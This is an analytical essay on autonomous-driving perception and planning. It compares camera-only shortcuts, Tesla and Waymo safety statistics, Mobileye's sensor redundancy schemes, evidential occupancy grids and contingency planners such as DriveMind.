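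Judging a car's distance from how high its bottom edge sits in the image works on a flat road with a level camera. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and the car is 30 metres away, the line of sight to the bottom of the car points 2.9 degrees below the horizon. When the driver brakes and the camera tilts down by one degree, the other car moves up in the image, and a network that didn't correct for the tilt would place it 46 metres away. The networks that van Dijk and de Croon tested corrected only partly for changes in camera pitch, so their errors would be smaller but in the same direction. The shortcut also has a benefit, since it let the networks judge the distance of objects that weren't in their training data.

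A planner can also score well without relying on its cameras. Zhiqi Li and colleagues showed this in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), which used nuScenes, a popular set of driving recordings. A simple model that received the car's own motion and no images scored about as well as published planners that used cameras. The car drives straight ahead in about three quarters of the recordings, so continuing at the same speed is usually close to what the driver did. A network can score well this way and still have learned little about when to stop.

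Vision-language models have a similar weakness. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) introduced DriveBench, which tested 12 such models on about 20,500 questions with clean, corrupted and missing images. When the image was poor or missing, the models often gave plausible answers based on general knowledge or hints in the question. The two 2026 experiments described earlier, with blank images and irrelevant objects, support the same conclusion.

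None of these networks is FSD, which is trained on far more data. FSD also uses video from several cameras, which gives it ways to judge distance that a single picture lacks. The experiments show that this kind of training readily produces shortcuts and that ordinary test scores can fail to reveal them. No one outside Tesla knows whether FSD has similar shortcuts.

Elluswamy agrees that such scores mislead. He said in 2025 that a network can look "amazing" when it is only compared with recorded driving, and then drive badly. Tesla therefore tests its driving network inside a second network that generates video in response to the car's actions, so a mistake changes the video the driving network receives next. Tesla can use this simulation to replay old failures with new software, or to change an ordinary scene so that another car cuts in. It can also have the driving network output the objects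 and road edges it has found, or an explanation of its decisions in words.

An engineer who finds a pedestrian in the network's extra outputs knows that the network had the information, but not that it affected the braking. The simulator may share the driving network's weaknesses, because both learn from the same driving data. Elluswamy says the two train differently and can be checked independently, which helps, but if the data contains few stopped cars in fog, the simulator may be poor at generating them and the driving network poor at noticing them.

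### Tesla's safety figures

Supporters could reply that results on the road matter more than what happens inside the network. Teslarati (2026) reports Tesla's North American figures of one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD engaged and one per 2.18 million miles in Teslas that people drove with active safety features on, including automatic emergency braking. The rate without FSD is about 2.4 times as high. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the national average as one per 660,000 miles.

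The national comparison is the weaker one. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman calls Tesla's report "marketing puffery" and notes that the average American car is more than 12 years old. Comparing Teslas with Teslas avoids that problem, but drivers still choose when to use FSD. *Article 39*, Tesla's evidence for European regulators, compares driving on the same class of road and finds 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD. It also states that the fleet-wide comparisons don't control for weather, traffic density or time of day, and that readers should not treat them as causal estimates.

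Suppose FSD and human drivers are equally safe, with 0.2 major collisions per million miles in easy conditions and 2 in hard ones. If hard conditions make up 20% of human-driven miles but only 2% of FSD miles, the average rates are 0.56 for humans and 0.24 for FSD. FSD would look 2.4 times as safe despite having no real advantage. These numbers are extreme, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but nobody outside Tesla can say how much of the gap would remain after accounting for it.

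Tesla's engineers drove 793,000 miles in Europe without a collision that the company attributed to FSD, but that distance is too short to rule out a true rate as high as one per 264,000 miles, far worse than the manual rate for major collisions. Newer figures from European customers are stronger evidence. EVwire (2026) reports no highway collisions in 26 million miles with FSD, against 88 in 267 million miles of manual driving with active safety. At the manual rate, the expected number in 26 million miles would be eight or nine, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but the difference could arise if drivers used FSD on easier trips.

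Federal crash counts have been rising. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further deaths in November. Such counts rise as the systems are used more. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that crashes in which airbags deployed rose by 186% off highways and 160% on them in the first nine months of 2026. Teslarati projected that miles driven with FSD would rise by about 135% over the year. Crashes may therefore have grown faster than miles, but city driving also made up a larger share of driving, and the crash counts include Autopilot.

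Tesla's robotaxis had a worse early record. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles in Austin, or one per 57,000 miles. Average drivers would have had about four, based on Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But the mileage is an estimate, and companies must report robotaxi crashes that a private driver might never mention. The crashes happened in the service's first months, when a safety monitor usually rode along, and the record doesn't show how many came from misreading the scene.

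An average can also hide poor performance in the conditions where a learned prior is most likely to fail. Suppose 1% of FSD's miles are in fog or glare, where human drivers have 2 major collisions per million miles and FSD has 6. Those miles would add 0.06 collisions per million to FSD's overall rate, which is 0.19 by Tesla's figures. FSD could therefore have three times the human collision rate in fog or glare and still match its published average, as long as its rate everywhere else was about 0.13 per million miles.

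## The case for independent sensors that check each other

A driving system has to guess less when it has a second measurement with different weaknesses. In the earlier example, the prior decided the label: the same faint return gave a posterior of 17% far from any crosswalk and 91% at a crosswalk. If another kind of sensor, with unrelated errors, adds equally strong evidence, the posterior rises to about 98% far from a crosswalk and 99.95% at one, so the prior makes almost no difference.

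Waymo and Mobileye, a company that supplies driver assistance systems to carmakers, both use cameras, radar and lidar for this reason. Waymo trains an encoder that merges the data from all three, while Mobileye wants channels that each interpret the whole scene independently.

### Merging data or comparing conclusions

Early fusion feeds raw or lightly processed data from all the sensors into one network. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and software compares the results.

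Early fusion makes better use of faint evidence than late fusion. Suppose the prior probability of a pedestrian on a road is 0.1%, the camera data raise the odds 8-fold, and the lidar data raise them 12-fold. Separately, the two sensors give probabilities of about 0.8% and 1.2%. If each detector reports only objects above 5%, late fusion receives nothing from either. Early fusion can multiply the two factors and get 8.8%, which is enough to report.

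When the sensors disagree, early fusion resolves the conflict inside the network using learned weights, and engineers see only the outcome. Late fusion keeps both sensors' outputs, but engineers then have to write a rule for choosing between them.

Mobileye objects to early fusion mainly because it produces a single model of the scene, however many sensors contribute. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) calls sensors used this way complementary, because the system relies on all of them together. If the lidar supplies distances and the camera supplies object types, neither can replace the other. Mobileye therefore developed one test car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone, aiming to combine the two systems in one vehicle. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, has a similar rule. According to *Safety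 integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), engineers may relax the requirements on redundant channels only if each channel meets the original safety requirement by itself.

A single network may also fail to learn from the sensor whose data is hardest to interpret. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a 2024 presentation by Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, and chief technology officer, Shalev-Schwartz, illustrates this with a toy problem in which the right answer is +1 or −1. Radar and lidar each report the answer directly but get the sign wrong with a small probability ε. The camera supplies three numbers whose product is the answer, again with an error rate of ε. Any one of those numbers is useless alone, so the network takes longer to learn to use the camera.

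Their theorem compares two ways of training. Separate networks for each sensor, combined by majority vote, easily reach an error on the order of ε². A single network trained on all the sensors stays at an error of ε for a time of about T ÷ ε, where T is the time it takes to learn from the camera alone. If ε is one in 1,000, the vote is wrong about three times in a million, and the single network is wrong about 1,000 times in a million until it has trained for roughly 1,000 times T. The likely reason is that radar and lidar already agree on the right answer in nearly every example. They contradict each other in only about two examples in 1,000, and almost nothing else pushes the network to learn what the camera adds.

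Mobileye's result shows that a network can receive data from three sensors and learn to ignore one, which fits the shortcuts that researchers have found in driving networks. But Mobileye designed the problem to make its point, and a developer could avoid this failure by training the camera part separately before joining the networks.

### How often two channels fail together

Mobileye argues for separate channels by multiplying their failure rates. In *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, Shashua compares the channels to two smartphones with different operating systems, which are very unlikely to crash at the same moment. By his rough figures, American drivers have one injury crash per 50,000 hours. A fleet of 100,000 robotaxis, each driving five hours a day, would drive 500,000 hours daily, so even cars ten times as safe as people would average one such crash a day. Shashua wants a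 perception system a thousand times better than people, or one failure in 50 million hours.

No company can drive that far to test each software update. But if a crash requires two independent channels to fail in the same hour, each can fail as often as about once in 7,000 hours, because 7,000 × 7,000 is about 50 million. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* estimates that this reduces the test data needed from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands.

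The saving depends on independence. Suppose each channel misses one object in 1,000. If the misses are unrelated, both channels miss the same object once in a million. Now suppose a tenth of each channel's misses come from a cause that affects both:

P(both miss) = 0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

Suppose two sensor channels each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same obstacle about once in a million. If a tenth of each channel's misses come from a cause that affects both, they miss together about once in 10,000, or 100 times as often. Nearly all of these joint misses come from the shared cause, so eliminating the coincidental ones would hardly change the rate. For shared misses to be as rare as coincidental ones, they could make up only about one in 1,000 of each channel's misses, and that share has to shrink as the channels improve.

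Testing the channels separately can't reveal the shared cause, because each channel misses one object in 1,000 with or without it. Engineers have to run both channels on the same objects and count the joint misses. If they find none in 30,000 objects, they can be about 95% confident that the joint miss rate is below one in 10,000. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million objects with no joint misses, so Mobileye still needs some of the test data it hopes to avoid collecting.

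Both channels could fail for the same reason. Thick fog weakens both cameras and lidar, which leaves the second channel relying on its radar. An overturned trailer may be missing from both sets of training examples. Mobileye also trains its networks to imitate a larger "teacher" network that runs offline. If the two channels learned from the same teacher, they would inherit the same mistakes. Mobileye's safety methodology nevertheless gives the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two channels' probabilities. The 2024 presentation states independence as an assumption.

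### Primary, guardian and fallback

Channels that disagree need a rule for what the car does. Suppose three sensors each miss 1% of real hazards and each ask for braking in 1% of situations without one. If their errors are independent, three simple rules give these results:

| The car brakes if | Needless braking | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Any sensor asks | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| Two of three ask | 0.03% | 0.03% |
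| All three ask | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

The first rule triples needless braking, as Shashua pointed out in a 2025 talk covered by Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*. Requiring two of the three systems to agree is a good compromise, but voting works only for yes-or-no questions. If three systems place the lane in three different positions, there is no majority.

Mobileye's answer is a scheme called primary, guardian and fallback, which works as follows:

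1. The primary system proposes an answer, such as the course of the lane.
2. The guardian judges whether that answer is valid. It proposes nothing itself.
3. If the guardian accepts the answer, the car uses it.
4. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the answer of the fallback, a separate system that has also worked out the lane.

In an invented example, roadworks have shifted a lane to the left, but the old lines are still visible. The primary plots a course along the old lines. The guardian checks that course against the lidar data, finds that it runs through a row of barriers, and rejects it. The fallback, which infers the lane from the paths of the cars ahead, plots a course along the shifted lane.

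The scheme fails only if at least two of its three systems fail. The guardian may accept a wrong answer from the primary, reject a right one when the fallback is wrong, or correctly reject a wrong one when the fallback is also wrong. If each system errs independently with probability ε, each combination has a probability of about ε², and the total is exactly 3ε² − 2ε³. A majority vote has the same error probability, and for yes-or-no questions the two methods are the same. In Mobileye's example, the camera is the primary, radar is the guardian and lidar is the fallback. If the camera and radar disagree about braking, the lidar must agree with one of them.

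The weak point is that nothing checks the fallback. *The Safety Shell* (2023), a comparison of cross-checking designs, finds limited fallback ability in two designs that add a single checking model of the scene. It also warns that one design may react to the checker's false alarms, and that engineers may develop the checker and the main system too closely together in the other.

BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives by itself in some conditions while a person stays ready to take over, combines both kinds of fusion. Its normal channel fuses data from all the sensors and plans a comfortable drive. Separate safety checks each use one kind of sensor, and the car switches to a safe fallback path only if the plan fails two or more checks. One faulty sensor therefore can't trigger the fallback, but neither can the only sensor that detects a real hazard.

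### Storing a disagreement in a grid

Sensors can also disagree about whether a patch of road is empty. Many systems divide the ground around the car into small cells and store the probability that each one is occupied. A value of 50% can mean either that no sensor has looked at the cell or that the sensors contradict each other. Bauer, Kuhnert and Eckstein (2020), in *Deep Inverse Sensor Models as Priors for evidential Occupancy Mapping*, recommend a grid based on Dempster-Shafer theory, which distinguishes these two cases.

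Each sensor divides a total belief of 1 among "free", "occupied" and "unknown". Suppose the camera gives one cell 0.6 for free and 0.4 for unknown, while the radar gives it 0.6 for occupied and 0.4 for unknown. Dempster's rule, as set out by van Kempen, Heidrich and colleagues (2023), in *Combined Registration and Fusion of Evidential Occupancy Grid Maps*, multiplies every belief of one sensor by every belief of the other:

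- Camera free × radar unknown = 0.24, which supports free.
- Camera unknown × radar occupied = 0.24, which supports occupied.
- Camera unknown × radar unknown = 0.16, which stays unknown.
- Camera free × radar occupied = 0.36, which is a contradiction.

The rule discards the contradiction and divides the remaining shares by 0.64 so that they add up to 1. The cell ends up with 0.375 for free, 0.375 for occupied and 0.25 for unknown. The software then calculates the probability that the cell is occupied by adding half the unknown share to the occupied share, which gives 0.375 + 0.125 = 50%. A cell that no sensor has looked at also comes out at 50%, but its unknown share is 1. If the planner has the shares, it can tell that a sensor has probably detected something in the first cell. Storing the discarded 0.36 would also help, because it measures how strongly the sensors disagreed.

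Some ordinary grids hide disagreement between sensors because they combine two sensors' occupancy probabilities with the formula 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). If one sensor gives a 90% chance that a cell is occupied and the other gives 10%, the result is 91%, so the second sensor slightly raises the estimate even though it found the cell probably free. In *Self-Assessment of Evidential Grid Map Fusion for Robust Motion Planning*, Schumann, Wodtko and colleagues (2024) instead classify cells as free, occupied, unknown or conflicting, and pass all four categories to the planner.

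In one simulation, a car had two lidars, one of which was turned five degrees out of line. This error misplaces an object by 2.6 metres at a distance of 30 metres but by only 0.9 metres at 10 metres, so many conflicts shrink as the car approaches. The planner may therefore choose a route through cells where the lidars conflict, with a penalty. The car must not drive over those cells, so the planner treats them as occupied once they are within a set distance. This approach lets the car move closer and measure again instead of giving up on the route.

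Poor alignment can also create false conflicts. Van Kempen and colleagues merged grids from two cars and found that Dempster's rule worked better than a trained network when the cars' positions were exact. When they added position errors, the network did better on most measures. A disagreement between cells may therefore come from an error in the car's estimate of where its sensors are pointing, even when nothing on the road is ambiguous.

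### Cost, false alarms and Tesla's radar

Extra sensors add cost, and even Mobileye counts the price of lidar against designs that depend on it. Uber's chief executive quoted $500 for a solid-state lidar, which comes to about a third of a cent per mile over 150,000 miles. The total cost is higher because a car needs several sensors, along with computing power, calibration and repairs. A robotaxi that earns fares all day can absorb that cost more easily than a cheap family car. Mobileye compromises by selling its camera system alone for driver assistance and adding radar and lidar for cars that drive themselves.

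Tesla's removal of radar raises the problem of false alarms. Musk's question about which sensor to trust when they disagree is hardest to answer for a car like Tesla's, which had only two kinds of long-range sensor and so no third to break a tie. If the car brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, the radar's false alarms are added to the camera's. If it brakes only when both do, the radar's misses are added instead.

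If two independent channels each err with a small probability ε and a third independent channel errs with probability q, a majority vote errs with probability ε² + 2ε(1 − ε)q. That is lower than ε whenever q is below one half, so adding even a mediocre third sensor to two good ones is better than relying on one good sensor. Tesla could also publish crash and phantom braking rates in fog, glare and darkness for cars of the same model that left the factory with and without radar within months of each other. Comparing those rates would show how much the radar had contributed.

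### Three sensors and one interpretation

The Uber test car in Tempe had cameras, radar and lidar, so its crash is the best evidence that redundant sensors do not guarantee redundant interpretation of their data. The software already had the woman's position, and a fourth type of sensor would have only measured it again.

A second interpretation could have caught the error if it had relied on a different prior. The earlier rough forecast from her last two positions would have done so, because it doesn't depend on what kind of object she was. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a similar design, in which several AI perception models vote and a separate path of simpler, non-AI algorithms serves as a backup. Mobileye builds some of this variety into its camera channel, which finds vehicles both by recognising their appearance and by triangulating between cameras. Appearance recognition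 may miss a truck with an unusual load, but triangulation can still locate its solid surface.

However, Mobileye passes the scene models from both channels through one set of driving rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The rules prepare for the worst that other road users might do within agreed limits, instead of predicting what they will probably do. This makes an error like the one in Tempe less likely than it was with Uber's system, which predicted movement from typical goals. But the channels only check each other's perception, and both depend on the same assumptions about behavior. If somebody behaves outside the agreed limits, the car could still respond too late even if both channels report that person's position correctly.

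### Waymo's crash record

Supporters of multiple sensors often point to Waymo's safety record. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its latest figures compare crashes over those miles with human driving in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
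| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts the crashes that companies must report to NHTSA, regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and mileage on the kinds of roads where it operates, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported, but leaves the other two human rates unadjusted. The comparison does not adjust for time of day. The serious-injury row is based on about three Waymo crashes against an expected 58, and the Waymo count could rise because it leaves out cases for which the company has not yet obtained a police report.

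An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, reached a similar but less dramatic conclusion. As described in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers read the narrative of each crash reported between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. About half of all human crashes never reach the police, so Waymo's true advantage may be larger. Both comparisons rely on Waymo's own mileage figures, the only ones available.

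*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS summary, also reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. This could be because lidar and radar measure the distance to the car ahead, but it could equally be because human drivers get distracted by their phones.

Neither comparison can separate the two, because human drivers differ from Waymo's cars in much more than their sensors. Waymo's cars also have detailed maps, can get help from a person and are never impaired by alcohol. Waymo also combines results from successive hardware and software versions, partly because splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to compare. No Waymo fleet runs the same software on cameras alone.

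Waymo could estimate how much lidar and radar contribute by replaying recorded drives with the lidar data removed, then with the radar data removed, and counting the hazards that its software missed or detected too late. It would have to retrain the software for each version, because a network trained with lidar would do badly without it even where the cameras captured enough to detect the hazard.

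Even a large effect would be stronger evidence for using several sensors than for keeping them in separate channels, because Waymo merges their data in one encoder. Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* reports that Mobileye plans its own robotaxis, with sensing systems that run in parallel and check one another. That approach has not yet been tested in the same way at Waymo's scale.

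## The case for carrying several interpretations forward

No sensor can measure what a pedestrian at the curb is about to do. Cameras, radar and lidar may agree on her position to within centimetres without showing whether she is waiting or about to cross. Engineers who favor carrying both interpretations forward argue that the software should wait to choose until the car has to act on the choice, and that the planner should receive every remaining interpretation with its probability.

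Uber's software in Tempe planned only for the current label. If it had kept even a 1% probability that a person was crossing while the label changed, that would have justified slowing down, because 1% is well above the braking threshold of about 0.1% for a driverless car.

The idea is older than self-driving cars. Multiple hypothesis tracking, which Donald Reid described in 1979, keeps several ways of linking detections to objects and drops those that later detections contradict. Planning under partial observation extends this to action by keeping a probability for each possible state of the world and choosing actions partly for the information they will bring. *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2021) describes how Meuleau and Smith planned a robotic rover's day this way, and how Hardy and colleagues later planned paths around an oncoming car that might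 turn across the road. *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (2019) reports tests on a Volkswagen. On a snow-covered road, the controller also kept a plan for ice, and the car left its ideal line so that that plan would still keep it on the road. More recent planners learn the possible futures from recorded driving, and DriveMind, a system from October 2026, describes them in words.

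### One first move, several plans

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, review the methods for planning over several interpretations. The car can make only one move now, whichever interpretation is true, but it can make different moves later, once new measurements show which one that is. The planner therefore looks for a single first move followed by a separate plan for each interpretation:

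cost of a first move = its immediate cost + Σ pᵢ × (cost of the best later plan if interpretation i is true)

Here pᵢ is the probability of interpretation i, and Σ adds up the results for all interpretations. The car makes whichever first move has the lowest total, then takes new measurements and recalculates.

Suppose a pedestrian ahead has a 0.2 probability of crossing and a 0.8 probability of waiting. The penalty is 1,000 for hitting her, 5 for a hard stop and 1 for slowing. One second later it will be clear what she is doing, and a car that has slowed will still have room to stop.

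| First move | Cost if she crosses | Cost if she waits | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 1,000 | 0 | 200 |
| Stop hard at once | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Slow, then decide | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 | 2 |

A planner that receives only the likelier label, "waits", calculates zero cost for continuing, so the car continues. A planner that receives both probabilities but has to fix its whole plan in advance stops hard, at a cost of 5. A planner that can decide later reduces the cost to 2, because it needs the hard stop in only one case out of five.

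Slowing has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of crossing is between about 0.1% and 80%, so the car should slow whether it estimates that chance at 2% or 20%. The choice depends more on whether the pedestrian's intention becomes clear within the next second. Suppose a pedestrian who is going to wait still looks undecided after a second with probability u, and the car then stops to be safe. The expected cost of slowing becomes 2 + 4u, which is higher than the cost of stopping at once if u is above 75%.

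The best choice also depends on distance. At 14 metres a second (31 mph), a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in 14 metres, ignoring reaction time. If it first slows gently for a second, at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 23 metres. If it keeps its speed for that second and then brakes, it needs 28. The table therefore applies to a pedestrian between 23 and 28 metres ahead. If she is farther away, the car can keep its speed for another second and still decide in time, at an expected cost of 1. If she is closer than 23 metres, slowing gently leaves too little room to stop, and the car should brake hard at once.

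The planner has to assume when it will be able to tell the interpretations apart. If it assumes too early a time, the car may run out of room before the planner knows which interpretation is right. If it assumes too late a time, the first move has to suit every interpretation for longer, and the car drives more cautiously than it needs to. Zheng and colleagues describe planners that set this time as they go, for example by waiting until the predicted paths have moved far enough apart, or by calculating the last moment at which the car can still respond safely to every interpretation.

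The number of combinations is another difficulty. Ten road users who might each do one of two things allow 1,024 combinations, and the planner has to finish its calculation within a fraction of a second. Engineers deal with this by removing branches, but Zheng and colleagues warn that this risks removing the one that matters. The planner then can't account for that interpretation, however carefully it weighs the others.

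### Planning for a car that no sensor has detected

A planner can also keep open the possibility that something is hidden from view. Waymo reported a collision in San Francisco in February 2024 with a cyclist who had been behind a delivery truck. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) cites it among the cases that motivated its planner.

In their simulation, a car travelling at 14 metres a second approaches the crest of a hill. Its view ahead shrinks from 50 metres to 15, and a stationary car may be waiting beyond the crest. They compared three versions of the same planner:

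- One considers only visible vehicles. It holds its speed and cannot stop when the stationary car comes into view.
- One adds a safety check that allows for hidden vehicles but acts only when the margin runs out. After about two seconds it brakes hard, whether or not a car is there. If the road is clear, it accelerates again until the next intervention.
- One takes the hidden vehicle into account while choosing its path. It slows early and smoothly, and it can stop if the stationary car is there.

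The simulated car brakes at up to 5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so it can stop within 15 metres only if it is travelling at about 11 metres a second or less. At its target speed of 15 metres a second, it would need about 25 metres. The third planner adjusts to this limit before the crest.

The method doesn't estimate the probability of a hidden car, so a wrong estimate can't affect it. The planner optimises for the likely case, a clear road, but accepts a move only if the car could still brake to avoid any hidden vehicle that obeys the rules. This guarantee depends on other assumptions, though. The simulation covers one lane, and the software detects every visible object perfectly. A car that loses track of visible vehicles in fog would not meet the second condition.

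### How DriveMind keeps four hypotheses

Nyberg and colleagues wrote out the possible hidden cars as ranges of positions and speeds. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMind*, use sentences instead. A small vision-language model keeps four hypotheses about the scene, each with a weight and a suggested manoeuvre (stop, decelerate, go straight or change lane). All four start at 25%. About twice a second, the system goes through these steps:

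1. The model rewrites each hypothesis using the new camera image, the car's last action, its speed and its recent path. "The pedestrian may cross" might become "the pedestrian has stepped off the curb."
2. In a separate pass, the model rates from 1 to 10 how well each hypothesis fits the image. The software rescales the rating to a score between 0 and 1.
3. The software multiplies each old weight by exp(score ÷ β), where β sets how strongly scores affect the weights. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
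4. If a few hypotheses hold nearly all the weight, the software draws four new ones in proportion to the weights. It asks the model to replace near-duplicates with different interpretations that still fit the image, and gives all four equal weight again.

A separate controller runs about ten times a second. The software turns the four hypotheses into lists of numbers, and the controller uses their weighted average and recent camera data to generate a path of eight points. It reuses the latest average until the slower model produces a new one.

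In one example, the car has to turn left near a cyclist at a crosswalk. The four hypotheses begin with equal weight. As the cyclist starts to cross, the weight on decelerating rises to 78%, and the remaining 22% is on stopping.

A hypothesis's weight can rise faster than the evidence justifies. Suppose β is 0.2 (an invented value), one hypothesis scores 0.9 and the other three score 0.5. The leading hypothesis rises from 25% to 71% after one update and 95% after two. The 95% would be right only if the two images were independent evidence, which successive images usually aren't.

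The fourth step can also distort the weights in the other direction. DriveMind imitates a particle filter, a standard tracking method that represents probabilities with many weighted guesses. After a particle filter draws new guesses, equal weights are correct because a likely guess now appears several times. DriveMind also equalizes the weights but replaces the copies, so under the published procedure a hypothesis that held 97% of the weight could drop to 25%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the weights show relative support and are not calibrated, so a weight of 78% doesn't mean the hypothesis is right 78% of the time.

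DriveMind also differs from contingency planning as Zheng and colleagues define it. Its controller gets one blended description and produces one path. The system doesn't calculate a separate plan for each hypothesis or weigh the consequences of a collision against those of a needless stop. If "stop" and "change lane" have equal weight, the car will slow down only if the controller learned that response from the recorded drives.

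### What DriveMind gained in simulation

Shi and colleagues tested DriveMind on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian. The success rate is the share of routes completed without any infraction. The comparison system used the same models but formed one new interpretation from each observation and carried nothing forward.

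| Type of scene | Driving score, one interpretation | Driving score, DriveMind | Success, one interpretation | Success, DriveMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming traffic | 42.7 | 63.2 | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Junction without signals | 54.4 | 74.4 | 16.7% | 30.0% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 53.3 | 70.2 | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| Obstacle or hazard | 84.0 | 98.7 | 73.3% | 96.7% |
| Merging | 72.0 | 85.6 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
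| Cut-in or lane change | 81.6 | 94.0 | 60.0% | 85.0% |
| Traffic flow or highway | 73.6 | 80.8 | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| Junction with signals | 58.8 | 64.6 | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| Emergency or accident | 88.0 | 91.7 | 76.0% | 84.0% |
| All routes | 68.5 | 81.4 | 41.4% | 54.1% |

The overall gain of about 13 points is far larger than the variation of about 1.4 points between repeated runs. The score improved most where the car had to work out what someone else intended, which is where carrying several interpretations forward should help most. In scenes where a pedestrian emerged from between parked cars, the score rose from 53 to 100.

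At junctions with signals, the success rate fell from 12% to 4%, although the driving score rose slightly. The fall could be due to chance, since the percentages would fit three successes in 25 runs and then one. But both rates are very low, and keeping several hypotheses about other people's intentions does little to help a car obey a red light. The system's score for handling traffic signs rose only from 34% to 37%.

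With two hypotheses instead of four, the driving score rose by only 1.5 points, to 70.0, and the success rate reached 48%. The two-hypothesis version began with only "go straight" and "stop", while the four-hypothesis version added "decelerate" and "change lane". In the pedestrian example, keeping both interpretations is worthwhile because the car can slow down, so a system without that option would lose most of the benefit. The test therefore can't separate the effect of the extra interpretations from the effect of the extra manoeuvres.

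DriveMind also drove more slowly. Its efficiency score, which measures speed relative to the surrounding traffic, fell from 135 to 115. A slower car has more time to react, but Shi and colleagues did not test a slower version of the comparison system. Slowing may be how carrying several interpretations forward is supposed to help, but the experiment doesn't show whether DriveMind slowed at the right moments or just more often.

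Shi and colleagues report unstable results from adding the method to other driving models, including SimLingo. They suggest that the models' design or earlier training may be responsible. Their own comparison system was also fairly weak. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists scores of 94.7 and 89.2 on the same benchmark for TFv6 and SparseDriveV2, which don't use DriveMind's method. Belief tracking may mostly repair mistakes that a better driving model wouldn't make.

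There is better evidence that the weights carry useful information. When the same hypotheses were all given equal weight, the system chose the same manoeuvre as an expert driver 78% of the time. With the model's own weights, it did so 93% of the time. The remaining failures occur in situations such as dense traffic, long blockages of the view, and objects appearing suddenly between two updates. The controller may use an old set of hypotheses for half a second, in which a car moving at 14 metres a second travels 7 metres.

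On NAVSIM, a benchmark that replays recorded scenes, the gain was much smaller, from 78.2 to 81.0. Other road users in NAVSIM don't react to the car, so an early misreading can't lead it into a worse situation later. Closed-loop tests, in which each action changes what happens next, therefore provide stronger evidence for or against the approach.

### Other closed-loop tests

Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025), in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested a simpler way to act on uncertainty. Their planner, EnDfuser, generates 128 possible paths from a single moment's sensor data. If the speeds in those paths vary too much, a rule makes the car brake.

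On LAV, a set of CARLA routes, the rule raised the driving score from 76.4 to 78.1. Scores varied by four or five points between runs, so even with 27 runs the difference could be chance. Driving slightly slower all the time raised the score by a similar amount but caused more routes to run out of time, which suggests that the rule braked at better moments.

On Longest6, which has longer routes and heavier traffic, the score fell slightly with the rule, from 62.6 to 61.9. Collisions with vehicles fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the car ran out of time more often, which cancelled the safety benefit. Wintel and colleagues also examined the 100 moments when the paths disagreed most. In 83, the car was interacting with another road user, but in the other 17 they could find no visible reason for the disagreement. Braking in those 17 would probably have been phantom braking.

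*CoPlanner* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the branching plan described above. It generates possible futures for the car and everyone around it. The futures share their first four seconds and then diverge, and the planner picks the path with the best average score across them. On 1,118 mostly ordinary scenes in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded drives, with traffic that reacts to the car, it scored 79.0. A similar planner without the shared first four seconds scored 75.3.

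Most of that advantage disappeared when both systems also used hand-written rules to improve the path. CoPlanner then scored 93.1 and Diffusion Planner 92.9. On 272 deliberately difficult scenes, CoPlanner scored 78.6 and Diffusion Planner 82.0. Zhong and colleagues attribute this loss to their scoring rule being less informative in those scenes.

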